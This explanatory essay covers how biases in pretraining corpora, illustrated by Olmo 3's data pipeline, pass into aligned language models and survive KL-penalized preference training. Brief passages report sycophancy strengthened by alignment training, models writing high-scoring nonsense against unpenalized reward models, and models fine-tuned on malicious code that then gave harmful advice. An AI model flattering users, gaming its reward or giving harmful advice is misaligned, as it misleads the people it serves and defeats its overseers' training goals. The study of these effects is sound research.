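# Pretraining data disclosure and the biases that training data pass on to aligned language models

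## How a language model is trained and where its text comes from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from a very large body of existing text called a corpus, most of which comes from the public web. Developers then train the model further on far smaller sets of examples and judgments so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines harmful requests. ChatGPT and Claude were both made this way.

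Some groups, languages and opinions take up much more of the corpus than others, and some groups appear mainly in what other people wrote about them. The model can learn these imbalances as bias, a systematic tilt in its output toward or against a group, an opinion or a value. The later training may not remove all of that bias. Most developers publish little about what their corpora contain, so outsiders have trouble checking for these imbalances.

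Olmo 3 is a useful example of how web text is turned into a chat model, because the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, has released its training data and code along with the finished models. It comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of the process.

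### From the web to a corpus

The raw material comes mostly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies large parts of the public web. The Olmo team took 104 of its snapshots, running to the end of 2024 and containing 252.6 billion documents, and filtered these documents with rules and classifiers. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites. Other rules removed documents that were very short or very long, consisted largely of symbols, or kept repeating themselves, and a language classifier kept only English. About 38.8 billion documents remained. Crude tests accounted for most of the removals. The length rules alone removed 103 billion documents, while the blocklist removed 2.3 billion.

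The team then deduplicated the data. Web crawls collect the same text many times because crawlers revisit pages and sites copy one another. Exact copies made up two thirds of the remaining documents. The team removed these first, then near-copies (such as the same article under a different header), then long passages that recurred across documents, which left 9.7 billion documents. After this step, how often a text appears on the web no longer determines how often the model is trained on it.

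The team used its own judgment instead of that popularity. One classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics, such as politics, religion and software development, and another scored their quality. To train the second classifier, the team used two sources of good examples, conversations between users and chatbots and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad examples were ordinary web text. "Quality" here therefore roughly means resemblance to a helpful explanation, and filtering by it also changes whose writing the model is trained on.

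The last step was to settle the data mixture, the share of training that each source receives. The team had web pages, academic PDFs, computer code, mathematical pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Its own crawler had gathered the PDFs without bypassing paywalls. The pool came to 9.3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). To choose a mixture, the researchers trained many tiny models, each on a different blend, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to test questions. They fitted a statistical model to the results and picked the blend with the best predicted average, which heavily favored science and software. Within each web topic, they also discarded the lowest-scoring 40 percent of the text and repeated the highest-scoring text up to seven times.

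The result is a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76 percent of it, academic PDFs 14 percent, code 7 percent and mathematical pages just under 3 percent. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.04 percent. The corpus includes the code about three times and the mathematical pages more than four times, while the web portion shrinks from 8.1 to 4.5 trillion tokens. Roughly one in eighty of the web documents the team started with reaches the model.

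The tests used to guide the choice of data mixture cover mathematics, code and question answering. They do not measure how the text portrays people or which opinions it favors, so any change in either was a side effect.

### Predicting the next token

Pretraining starts with a model whose parameters are random. The model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Because the correct answer is always the next token in the text, nobody has to label the data, so the method can use trillions of tokens.

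As a formula, training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that token after seeing the ones before it. The loss at a position is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of one. It grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero.

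A model that does well by this measure reproduces the frequencies of its corpus. Suppose that a corpus contains 100 sentences about engineers, each of which reaches a point where a pronoun must follow, and that 90 of them continue with "he" and 10 with "she". Apart from the pronoun, nothing in the sentences helps to tell them apart. If the model gives "he" the probability $p$ and "she" the rest, its average loss at that point is

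$$-0.9\,\ln p \;-\; 0.1\,\ln(1-p)$$

A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability, with $p = 0.5$, has a loss of 0.69. At $p = 0.99$, the loss is 0.47, because the model gives a very low probability to "she" in the ten sentences where it appears. The loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when the model gives "he" a probability of exactly 0.9.

The same holds in general. If $q$ stands for the frequencies with which different tokens follow a given context in the corpus, the average loss in that context splits into two parts:

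$$-\sum_w q(w)\log p(w) \;=\; H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first part, the entropy of $q$, depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. Neither part depends on whether the corpus frequencies match those in the real world. If 70 percent of real engineers were men, the best predictor of this corpus would still give "he" a probability of 90 percent.

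A model's predictions depend on the frequencies in its training text after filtering and repetition. If a quality classifier gave high scores to the ten sentences with "she" and the developers repeated them seven times, the model would read 90 sentences with "he" and 70 with "she", and the best prediction of the probability of "he" would drop to 56 percent. Someone who knew only the original web pages would get this figure badly wrong.

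The model learns what follows "the engineer said that" separately from what follows "Maria, the engineer, said that", so it can have many different biases that each appear only with certain wording. Because real contexts seldom recur word for word, the model has to generalize from similar ones, and its predictions match corpus frequencies only approximately.

Finally, how a developer generates text from the model can increase a skew. If the program always takes the most probable token, the 90 percent in the example becomes 100. Many systems sample at a reduced "temperature", which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.6, the 90 percent becomes about 97.5.

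### Mid-training

After pretraining, Olmo 3 goes through a shorter phase called mid-training, which has the same objective but uses more selected text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, describes the purpose of mid-training as adding new knowledge and repairing weak capabilities. Olmo 3's mid-training uses 100 billion tokens. Just over a quarter of them come from web pages, about a fifth are mathematics, and about another fifth are code. The rest includes quiz questions, worked reasoning, academic PDFs and instructions with answers.

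Ettinger and colleagues label about 58 percent of this text as synthetic, which mostly means that another language model wrote or rewrote it. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini produced one portion, of 5.9 billion tokens, by turning Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. In a further phase, the models train on long documents so that they can handle longer inputs. This phase uses 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger.

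The result is the base model. Olmo 3's base model is only loosely a mirror of the internet, as base models are often described, because its developers chose the mixture of training text and that text already included a good deal of chatbot prose by this point.

### From base model to chatbot

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write five more questions, as if continuing a page of exam exercises. Post-training, which is all the training that follows the base model, makes it respond dependably in conversation. The result is the aligned model that users talk to. Olmo 3 has several versions, and the one named Instruct is the ordinary chatbot.

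Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model trains on prompts paired with the answers that the developers want. The loss is still next-token prediction, as Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* The argument about frequencies therefore also applies to SFT, though the body of text is much smaller. The Instruct version uses 2.15 million prompts, about 300,000 of them from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Other language models wrote many of the answers.

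Instruct starts this stage from a sibling model, Olmo 3 Think, rather than from the base model. Think had already trained on more than two million examples, many with step-by-step reasoning from two Chinese models, QwQ and DeepSeek R1. The Olmo team removed examples in which that reasoning reflected Chinese political values, so it evidently took seriously the possibility that a model could pass on its leanings through the training answers it writes.

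The next stage is preference training, which uses judgments about which of two answers is better. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Olmo 3 uses a more direct method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, using a formula that also helps keep the model close to its starting point.

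Olmo 3's preference pairs were built without human raters. In many pairs, the preferred answer comes from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters, on the assumption that the large model does better. For other pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The Instruct version uses about 260,000 pairs.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers that pass the check more likely. The program compares answers to mathematical problems with known solutions, runs tests on code, and checks that answers comply with instructions such as a word limit. Open-ended conversation has no such test, so another language model grades those answers from 0 to 1. Instruct trains on about 172,000 prompts at this stage.

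### How the stages compare in size

The developers count the early stages in tokens and the later ones in prompts, so the stages are hard to compare. Ceron and colleagues list file sizes, which serve as a common unit, for four of the datasets used to train the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Stage (Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion parameters) | Amount of data | File size |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 4.05 TB |
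| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | 180 GB |
| Long-document phase | 50 billion tokens | not listed |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.15 million prompts with answers | 3 GB |
| Preference training | 260,000 pairs of answers | 0.81 GB |
| Reinforcement learning | 172,000 prompts | not listed |

By file size, the pretraining data are about 1,350 times as large as the fine-tuning data and 5,000 times as large as the preference data. These ratios are rough because the pretraining files must be compressed, since they take up less than one byte per token, and the other files may be compressed to a different degree. The pretraining data would still be much larger than the other two sets even if the ratios were off by a lot.

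Later training also takes less time and computing power than building the base model, though the gap is smaller than it is for data. Training the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including 47 days for the stages up to the base model. Counting prompts understates reinforcement learning the most, because the model generates its own training text during that stage, and the Think models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer. The team later continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, with a dataset of roughly 100,000 prompts. This extension used about 12 percent as much processor time as the initial pretraining run.

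The amount of data used in a training stage does not determine how much that stage influences the model. The later stages adjust the parameters last, and they train the model directly on the kind of answer that a user sees. A few hundred thousand examples are enough to turn a program that continues text into one that converses, though how much else they change is a separate question.

### The idea of a neutral base

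For some years developers tended to treat pretraining as a source of general ability and post-training as the stage where values came in. This shows more in how they divided up the work than in explicit statements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps, from collecting feedback to optimizing the model, with pretraining as an optional "Step 0" before them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the reward model as the place where "values are actively encoded into the system". It also quotes a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues, who held that learning from feedback was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided there was enough feedback.

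There were decent reasons for this view. The next-token objective contains no term for good or bad, and a base model will continue a socialist pamphlet as readily as a libertarian one, so it seemed to have no position of its own. The feedback stage, by contrast, visibly involved people who had instructions about what to prefer. It was also the stage that a developer could afford to repeat if the results were poor.

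As the toy corpus suggests, a predictor that has matched a skewed corpus is skewed before anyone gives it feedback. Even when a prompt names no side, the answer is weighted by what the corpus contained. Ceron and colleagues compared the political stances in the training data of three open model families with the stances that the models expressed. The two were strongly correlated across eight policy issues, and the stances were present in most of the base models and persisted through post-training. A correlation over eight issues cannot prove that the data caused the stances, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that base models have no stances.

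The feedback stage can also add bias. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, for reasons that remained unclear, and they note that OpenAI had selected its raters partly for agreement with its own researchers. The dispute is now mostly about how much of an aligned model's bias was there before post-training and how much of that bias post-training can remove.

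## What it means for a bias to pass from data to model and to outlast later training

Researchers use the word "bias" for many different things and often leave it undefined. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that about a third gave no moral reason for objecting to the behavior they studied. Thirty papers cited the unfair allocation of jobs, credit or similar goods as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

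To measure a bias, in the sense of a systematic tilt in a model's output, a researcher has to choose a set of prompts, a score for the answers and a reference value. The bias is the average score minus the reference:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,s(y)\,] - r$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer to it from the model $p$, $s(y)$ is the score of that answer and $r$ is the reference. If the prompts ask for stories about engineers, the score could be 1 if the engineer is a woman and 0 if the engineer is a man. The reference could be the share of women among real engineers or one half, and the bias measured in the same stories depends on which is used.

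A bias is systematic if it persists through changes that should not matter. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya et al., 2026) tested six models on pairs of candidates with identical qualifications, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalized group. When the models had to pick one, all six favored the candidate who came first in the prompt. The main tests always put the privileged candidate first, so this order effect could easily have been mistaken for a social bias. When the results were averaged over both orders, the models tended to favor the marginalized candidate.

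The formula leaves open whether a tilt is a fault, and philosophers disagree about whether "bias" has such a neutral sense. Thomas Kelly thinks it does, according to a review of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For Kelly, a bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard, and calling a coin biased does not criticize it. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against the neutral sense. The neutral sense is still useful for measurement, because people who disagree about whether a tilt is wrong can agree on how large it is.

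### Five kinds of bias

| Kind | What tilts | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed representation | How often a group appears | The share of women in stories about engineers |
| Stereotyped association | Which traits or roles go with a group | Whether "lazy" is more probable than "diligent" in a sentence about Italy |
| Political stance | Support for one side of a political dispute | How often the model agrees with a court ruling on abortion |
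| Value preference | The weight given to general goods such as liberty or tradition | A choice between two actions that serve different goods |
| Cognitive bias | How irrelevant features of a problem affect a judgment | Whether the answer changes when the same odds appear as gains or as losses |

Cognitive bias fits the definition only loosely, since it need not favor any group or opinion. But the same question arises about where it comes from, and Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) concluded in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that pretraining is its main cause.

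Later training can change how often a model portrays a group (skewed representation) without removing its stereotypes about that group (stereotyped association). In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had Olmo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and 3.1 times after the final reinforcement learning stage. Yet carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. An average over all occupations would show the large overall change but hide these remaining stereotypes, which appear when occupations are compared.

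### Two hard cases

If nine in ten nurses are women, a model that gives this figure when asked is unbiased relative to labor statistics. The same model is biased relative to equal treatment if it favors a woman for a nursing job because most nurses are women.

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, uses nurses to explain why pretraining does not separate associations that are acceptable to rely on from those that are not. Working in healthcare is part of what the word "nurse" means. Nurses also often wear blue at work, which is not part of the word's meaning but is a harmless fact to rely on. It may be just as true that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is a nurse. In the training text, all three are patterns of words that occur together.

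Some aligned models distinguish between who is likely to be chosen and who should be. Bhargava and colleagues asked both questions about each of 697 scenarios and subtracted the rate of equal treatment in the predictions from the rate in the decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55, so it often predicted discrimination that it did not practice. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, partly because it tended to treat the candidates equally even when asked for a prediction. A fairness test that asked only one of the two questions would miss this difference. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, likewise keep descriptive and normative tests separate and advise against averaging them.

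The other hard case is a model whose opinions match its corpus but not the public's. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases with the views of at least 1,500 Americans on each case. A language model also rated how far documents in five public corpora supported each ruling. The answers of OLMo-7B-Instruct, an ancestor of Olmo 3, correlated with its own corpus at 0.63 but did not correlate significantly with public opinion.

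Whether this counts as bias depends on the standard. The reviewer of Kelly's book argues that people who once believed the sun went around the earth were not biased, because they followed the evidence they had. By that reasoning, a model that faithfully follows a lopsided corpus is not biased either. But Kelly also recognizes a norm of accuracy, which such a model could violate. The formula gives the model one tilt relative to the corpus and another relative to the public. The corpus is the right comparison for tracing where an opinion came from, and the public is one possible comparison for judging its effects. Neither comparison is neutral, which is one reason to speak of a political "stance" rather than a bias.

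A correlation cannot establish even that a model "matches its corpus," because the correlation would stay the same if the model's support for every ruling rose by 20 percentage points.

### Three grades of evidence for transfer

Transfer occurs when a skew in the corpus passes into the model's behavior. Evidence for it comes in three grades: association, intervention and mechanism. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected all three in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*.

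**Association** means that the data and the model agree. Yahia and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "lazy" or "diligent" in a sentence about Italians. They measured how strongly each word goes with the group in the corpus, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v) = \log\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

The association score is positive when two words occur together more often than expected by chance. At the start of training, the models' preferences were unrelated to these corpus statistics. From step 2,000 onward, the models tended to show a stronger stereotyped preference on sentences whose stereotype was stronger in the corpus.

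Agreement between a model and a corpus does not show that the model's bias came from that corpus. In the Supreme Court study, six of the eight models correlated with three of the public corpora, although most of the six had not trained on those exact corpora. Large web corpora resemble one another and all reflect the same society.

**Intervention** means that changing the data changes the model, with everything else held fixed. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different data mixtures. Without Reddit in the data, gender scores moved closer to balance on both tests, while race scores moved in opposite directions. Among ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting conditions, scores on one test varied by about 4 percentage points overall and by 19 points on items about physical appearance, so a small difference between two single training runs is weak evidence.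 Even a clear result shows only that such data can cause the bias, and a commercial model may have acquired the same bias in another way.

**Mechanism** means that researchers find the internal cause. Yahia and colleagues added noise to the model's representation of the word that names the group, which weakened the stereotyped preference. They then restored the original internal activity at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference came back:

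$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

$L$ is the average log-probability of the stereotyped sentences minus that of their counterparts. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. Copying activity from a base model into its post-trained version restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, and copying in the other direction also worked. This suggests that post-training left the internal representation largely intact, at least in these models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The method locates the bias inside the network but does not identify the documents it came from, so fully establishing transfer also requires evidence about the data.

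### Persistence, amplification and creation

A transferred bias persists if it survives post-training. Finding the same bias before and after post-training is not enough to show persistence, because the fine-tuning data might contain the same skew and reintroduce it. Swapping fine-tuning data between models is one way to separate the two explanations.

A bias is amplified if it moves further from the reference, either between corpus and base model or during post-training. It is created if the aligned model has a tilt that the base model lacked. Post-training can also reverse a bias, and some common measures don't show the reversal. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) measured how far the gender balance of 220 occupations lay from an even split. The average distance, which ignores direction, was 0.25 in the corpus, 0.35 in the base model OLMo 7B and 0.25 again in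 its Instruct version. Post-training did more than undo the amplification. The corpus leaned toward men in all but 28 occupations, while the Instruct model over-represented women in most occupations.

Thaler and colleagues, like Gadhia and colleagues, had to prompt the base model with unfinished text and the later models with direct requests. Some of the measured change may therefore come from the difference in prompts.

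Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, may be a bias that alignment training creates. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models almost never follow cues about the user's beliefs, while aligned models often do. The base models did contain a faint internal trace of the tendency, which alignment training made three to five times as strong. Casper and colleagues, however, cite work that found sycophancy in pretrained models too. Whether a bias counts as created or amplified can therefore depend on how sensitive the test is and whether it examines the model's answers or its internal representations.

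The origin of a created or reversed bias can be hard to find. In the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7 percent more female than male words, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were male. Neither fact explains the shift toward women. The shift may come from the training that Instruct inherits from Olmo 3 Think.

### Five readings of "cannot fully remove"

The claim that human feedback cannot fully remove a bias can mean at least five things, and they need different evidence.

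| Reading | Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Default persistence | Standard post-training does not remove the bias | The bias the base model had is still there after ordinary post-training | The bias falls to zero in model after model |
| 2. Resistant remainder | Some of the bias survives training aimed at it | The bias levels off above zero as data and effort increase | The bias disappears, including on tests unlike the training examples |
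| 3. Hidden bias | The bias disappears from direct answers but remains in the model | Direct tests find nothing, while indirect tests or internal probes still find the base model's bias | Indirect tests and internal probes find nothing either |
| 4. Returning bias | The bias comes back after further fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on neutral data revives it, and does not produce it in a model that never had it | The bias stays away, or appears equally in both models |
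| 5. Impossibility in principle | No method can remove the bias from a language model | A sound general argument | One useful language model from which the bias is demonstrably gone |

Default persistence is the weakest claim and the easiest to test. Yahia and colleagues found that overall bias scores stayed roughly level through post-training in models of up to 13 billion parameters. But ordinary post-training is mostly aimed at other goals, so a bias that survives it isn't necessarily hard to remove.

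Showing that some of a bias resists later training requires a serious attempt to remove it. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) made a partial attempt in *Aligning to What?*. They trained Llama 3 8B with three preference methods on data meant to make it helpful and harmless, and the pattern of its associations with speakers of African American English hardly changed. The pattern also held when they trained the model on preference data translated into that dialect. However, these examples exposed the model to the dialect without teaching it to judge the dialect's speakers fairly, so a more direct attempt might do better.

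A bias is hidden only if it no longer appears in direct answers. The internal evidence from Yahia and colleagues does not meet this condition, since the models' output still showed the stereotyped preferences. Dialect prejudice is the best-known candidate, because a model may speak well of Black Americans when asked about them and still associate their dialect with bad traits. But the direct and indirect tests might instead measure two separate biases, only one of which post-training affected. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that what both tests measure had the same internal cause in the base model.

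A test for a returning bias needs the control model in the table, because fine-tuning can change behavior on subjects unrelated to the training. Resnik describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write malicious code and found that the models also gave harmful advice about marriage. The experiment shows that narrow training can have wide effects, but the harmful advice was not an old bias that earlier training had removed.

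Failed attempts to remove a bias cannot prove that removal is impossible, because the next method might work. Resnik argues more generally that pretraining rewards only accurate prediction of text, so the model has no basis for separating acceptable patterns from unacceptable ones, and later adjustments must work with what it has already learned. The premise is sound for pretraining, but the argument is weaker for later training, which does supply a signal about what is acceptable. The models that predicted discrimination but did not discriminate themselves suggest that such a signal, or something else in their training, can have some effect. Resnik anticipates this objection, replying that good answers prove little about the underlying representations and asking how anyone would know that no deeper bias remained. This is a fair warning about tests, but the claim could not be refuted if no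 result could ever count as removal.

Casper and colleagues call a problem with RLHF "fundamental" if solving it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, so changing the pretraining data could still correct a bias that human feedback cannot. They classify the harmful biases of human evaluators as "tractable".

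## Why preference training keeps much of the base model

Preference training rewards a model for giving the answers that people or other models prefer, but most versions of it also charge the model for moving away from its starting point. The argument that a bias will survive this stage has four premises:

1. Preference training looks for the best trade-off between high reward and closeness to the starting model.
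2. At the best trade-off, the odds between two answers equal the starting model's odds times a factor that depends only on the difference in reward.
3. Rewards seldom distinguish between answers that differ mainly in the bias.
4. The starting model still has the base model's bias.

The second premise follows mathematically from the first. The last two are empirical claims about training data and models, and they hold only in some cases.

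### The best trade-off

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard objective for a model $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL penalty, in which $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away from that model is penalized, so when $\beta$ is high, only a large gain in reward justifies a given change.

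Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, a model would maximize its reward by giving the top-scoring answer every time. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Real reward models are also imperfect, and Casper and colleagues note that language models trained against them without a penalty have often learned to write nonsense that scores well.

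To find the model with the highest $J$, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective leaves only two terms:

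$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal model. DPO aims for the same optimum. It uses the formula for $r$ above to write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model.

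Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another removes $Z(x)$ and gives the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Korbak and colleagues pointed out that this is Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the optimal model is the posterior. The mathematics was already familiar from research that treats decision-making as statistical inference, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes in a short proof of the same result. Korbak and colleagues added the interpretation that preference training updates what a language model would have written anyway rather than replacing it.

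Casper and colleagues note that in RLHF the pretrained model is usually both the starting point of training and the reference for the penalty, so it strongly influences the final model. They see no principled reason, only convenience, for using a model of web text as the prior, and they warn that its harmful biases can persist. They still consider the problem "tractable" within RLHF.

### Nine to one

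Suppose the starting model continues a sentence from the toy corpus about engineers with "he" nine times out of ten. If both versions earn the same reward, the exponential equals one and the odds remain 9 to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that this holds at every strength of the penalty. Lowering $\beta$ makes the model more responsive to differences in reward, so it has no effect when the rewards are equal.

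To bring the odds to parity, the version with "she" needs a reward advantage of $\beta\ln 9$, or about $2.2\beta$.

| Reward advantage of "she" | Odds of "he" to "she" | Probability of "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1.1β | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2.2β | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4.4β | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Half the necessary advantage lowers the probability only from 90 to 75 percent, which is less than half of the way to 50 percent. But the required advantage grows slowly with the skew. Odds of 99 to 1 would need an advantage of about $4.6\beta$, roughly twice as much as odds of 9 to 1.

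These advantages can be small in practice. Reward models usually learn from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, parity requires a reward difference of 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing the "she" version about 55 percent of the time. A slight but consistent preference would therefore cancel a 9 to 1 skew toward "he", and an equally slight preference for "he" would increase the skew to 81 to 1.

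Real answers differ in more than a pronoun. For two groups of answers, such as stories with a male engineer ($A$) and stories with a female one ($B$), the formula becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\,e^{r/\beta}\mid A\,]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\,e^{r/\beta}\mid B\,]}$$

Preference training keeps the starting model's odds between two groups of outputs if both groups have the same distribution of rewards, but it changes those odds if one group has more of another trait that raters like. Suppose the starting model writes warmer stories about women and raters like warmth. Training will then raise the share of stories about women, even if no rater considered gender.

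### Whether real preference data are neutral

Preference data could in principle contain a strong signal about any bias. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how strong its signal about values is in practice. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and, at many points during training, asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic.

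Preference training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, changed these stances little. The preferred and rejected answers in such datasets have nearly identical distributions of values, so the training favored no stance much over another, which is close to the equal-reward case.

Preference training can still shift a model's stances noticeably. On the three topics for which Bhatia and colleagues give figures, DPO changed the probability of any stance by at most 13 percentage points and PPO, the classic reinforcement learning method, by at most 20. A third method, SimPO, raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. This larger shift fits the theory, since SimPO has no reference model, but other differences between SimPO and the other two methods could also explain it.

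The same experiments cast more doubt on the premise that the starting model still has the base model's bias. Preference training normally begins after supervised fine-tuning, so its reference model is the fine-tuned one. In Bhatia and colleagues' runs, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, barely changed that probability but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

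The formula doesn't determine what fine-tuning keeps from the base model. The KL penalty protects whatever is there after fine-tuning, whether that is a new political stance that replaced the old one or a stereotype that fine-tuning left alone. Experiments that copied internal activity between base and post-trained models suggest that stereotypes can survive fine-tuning in this way.

### The reward model as a second channel

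In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, which developers usually also build from a pretrained language model. They replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, then train the whole model on pairs of answers. This training does not necessarily override what the language model learned in pretraining.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. It used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This produces a complete ranking without sampling. Earlier work with this method had compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one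 built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its top score to "Freedom".

To see whether this was a wider pattern, the researchers used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into two groups. "Agency" words concern individual goals, like "freedom", "success" and "ability". "Communion" words concern relationships, like "love", "family" and "friends". For the main comparison, they scored only nouns from this dictionary and a second one on moral values. They used 54 variants of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

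The models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the models built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which suggests that the rankings reflect approval and not just familiarity with the words. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, conventionally a small to medium effect. On average, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both groups. The Gemma group averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama group averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

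The second dictionary, which covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, gave less clear results. The two families differed in the same way on words about authority, loyalty and sanctity whether the question was about the best or the worst thing. A model that ranks a word highly for both questions may give that word a high probability whichever question is used.

#### Tracing the difference to pretraining

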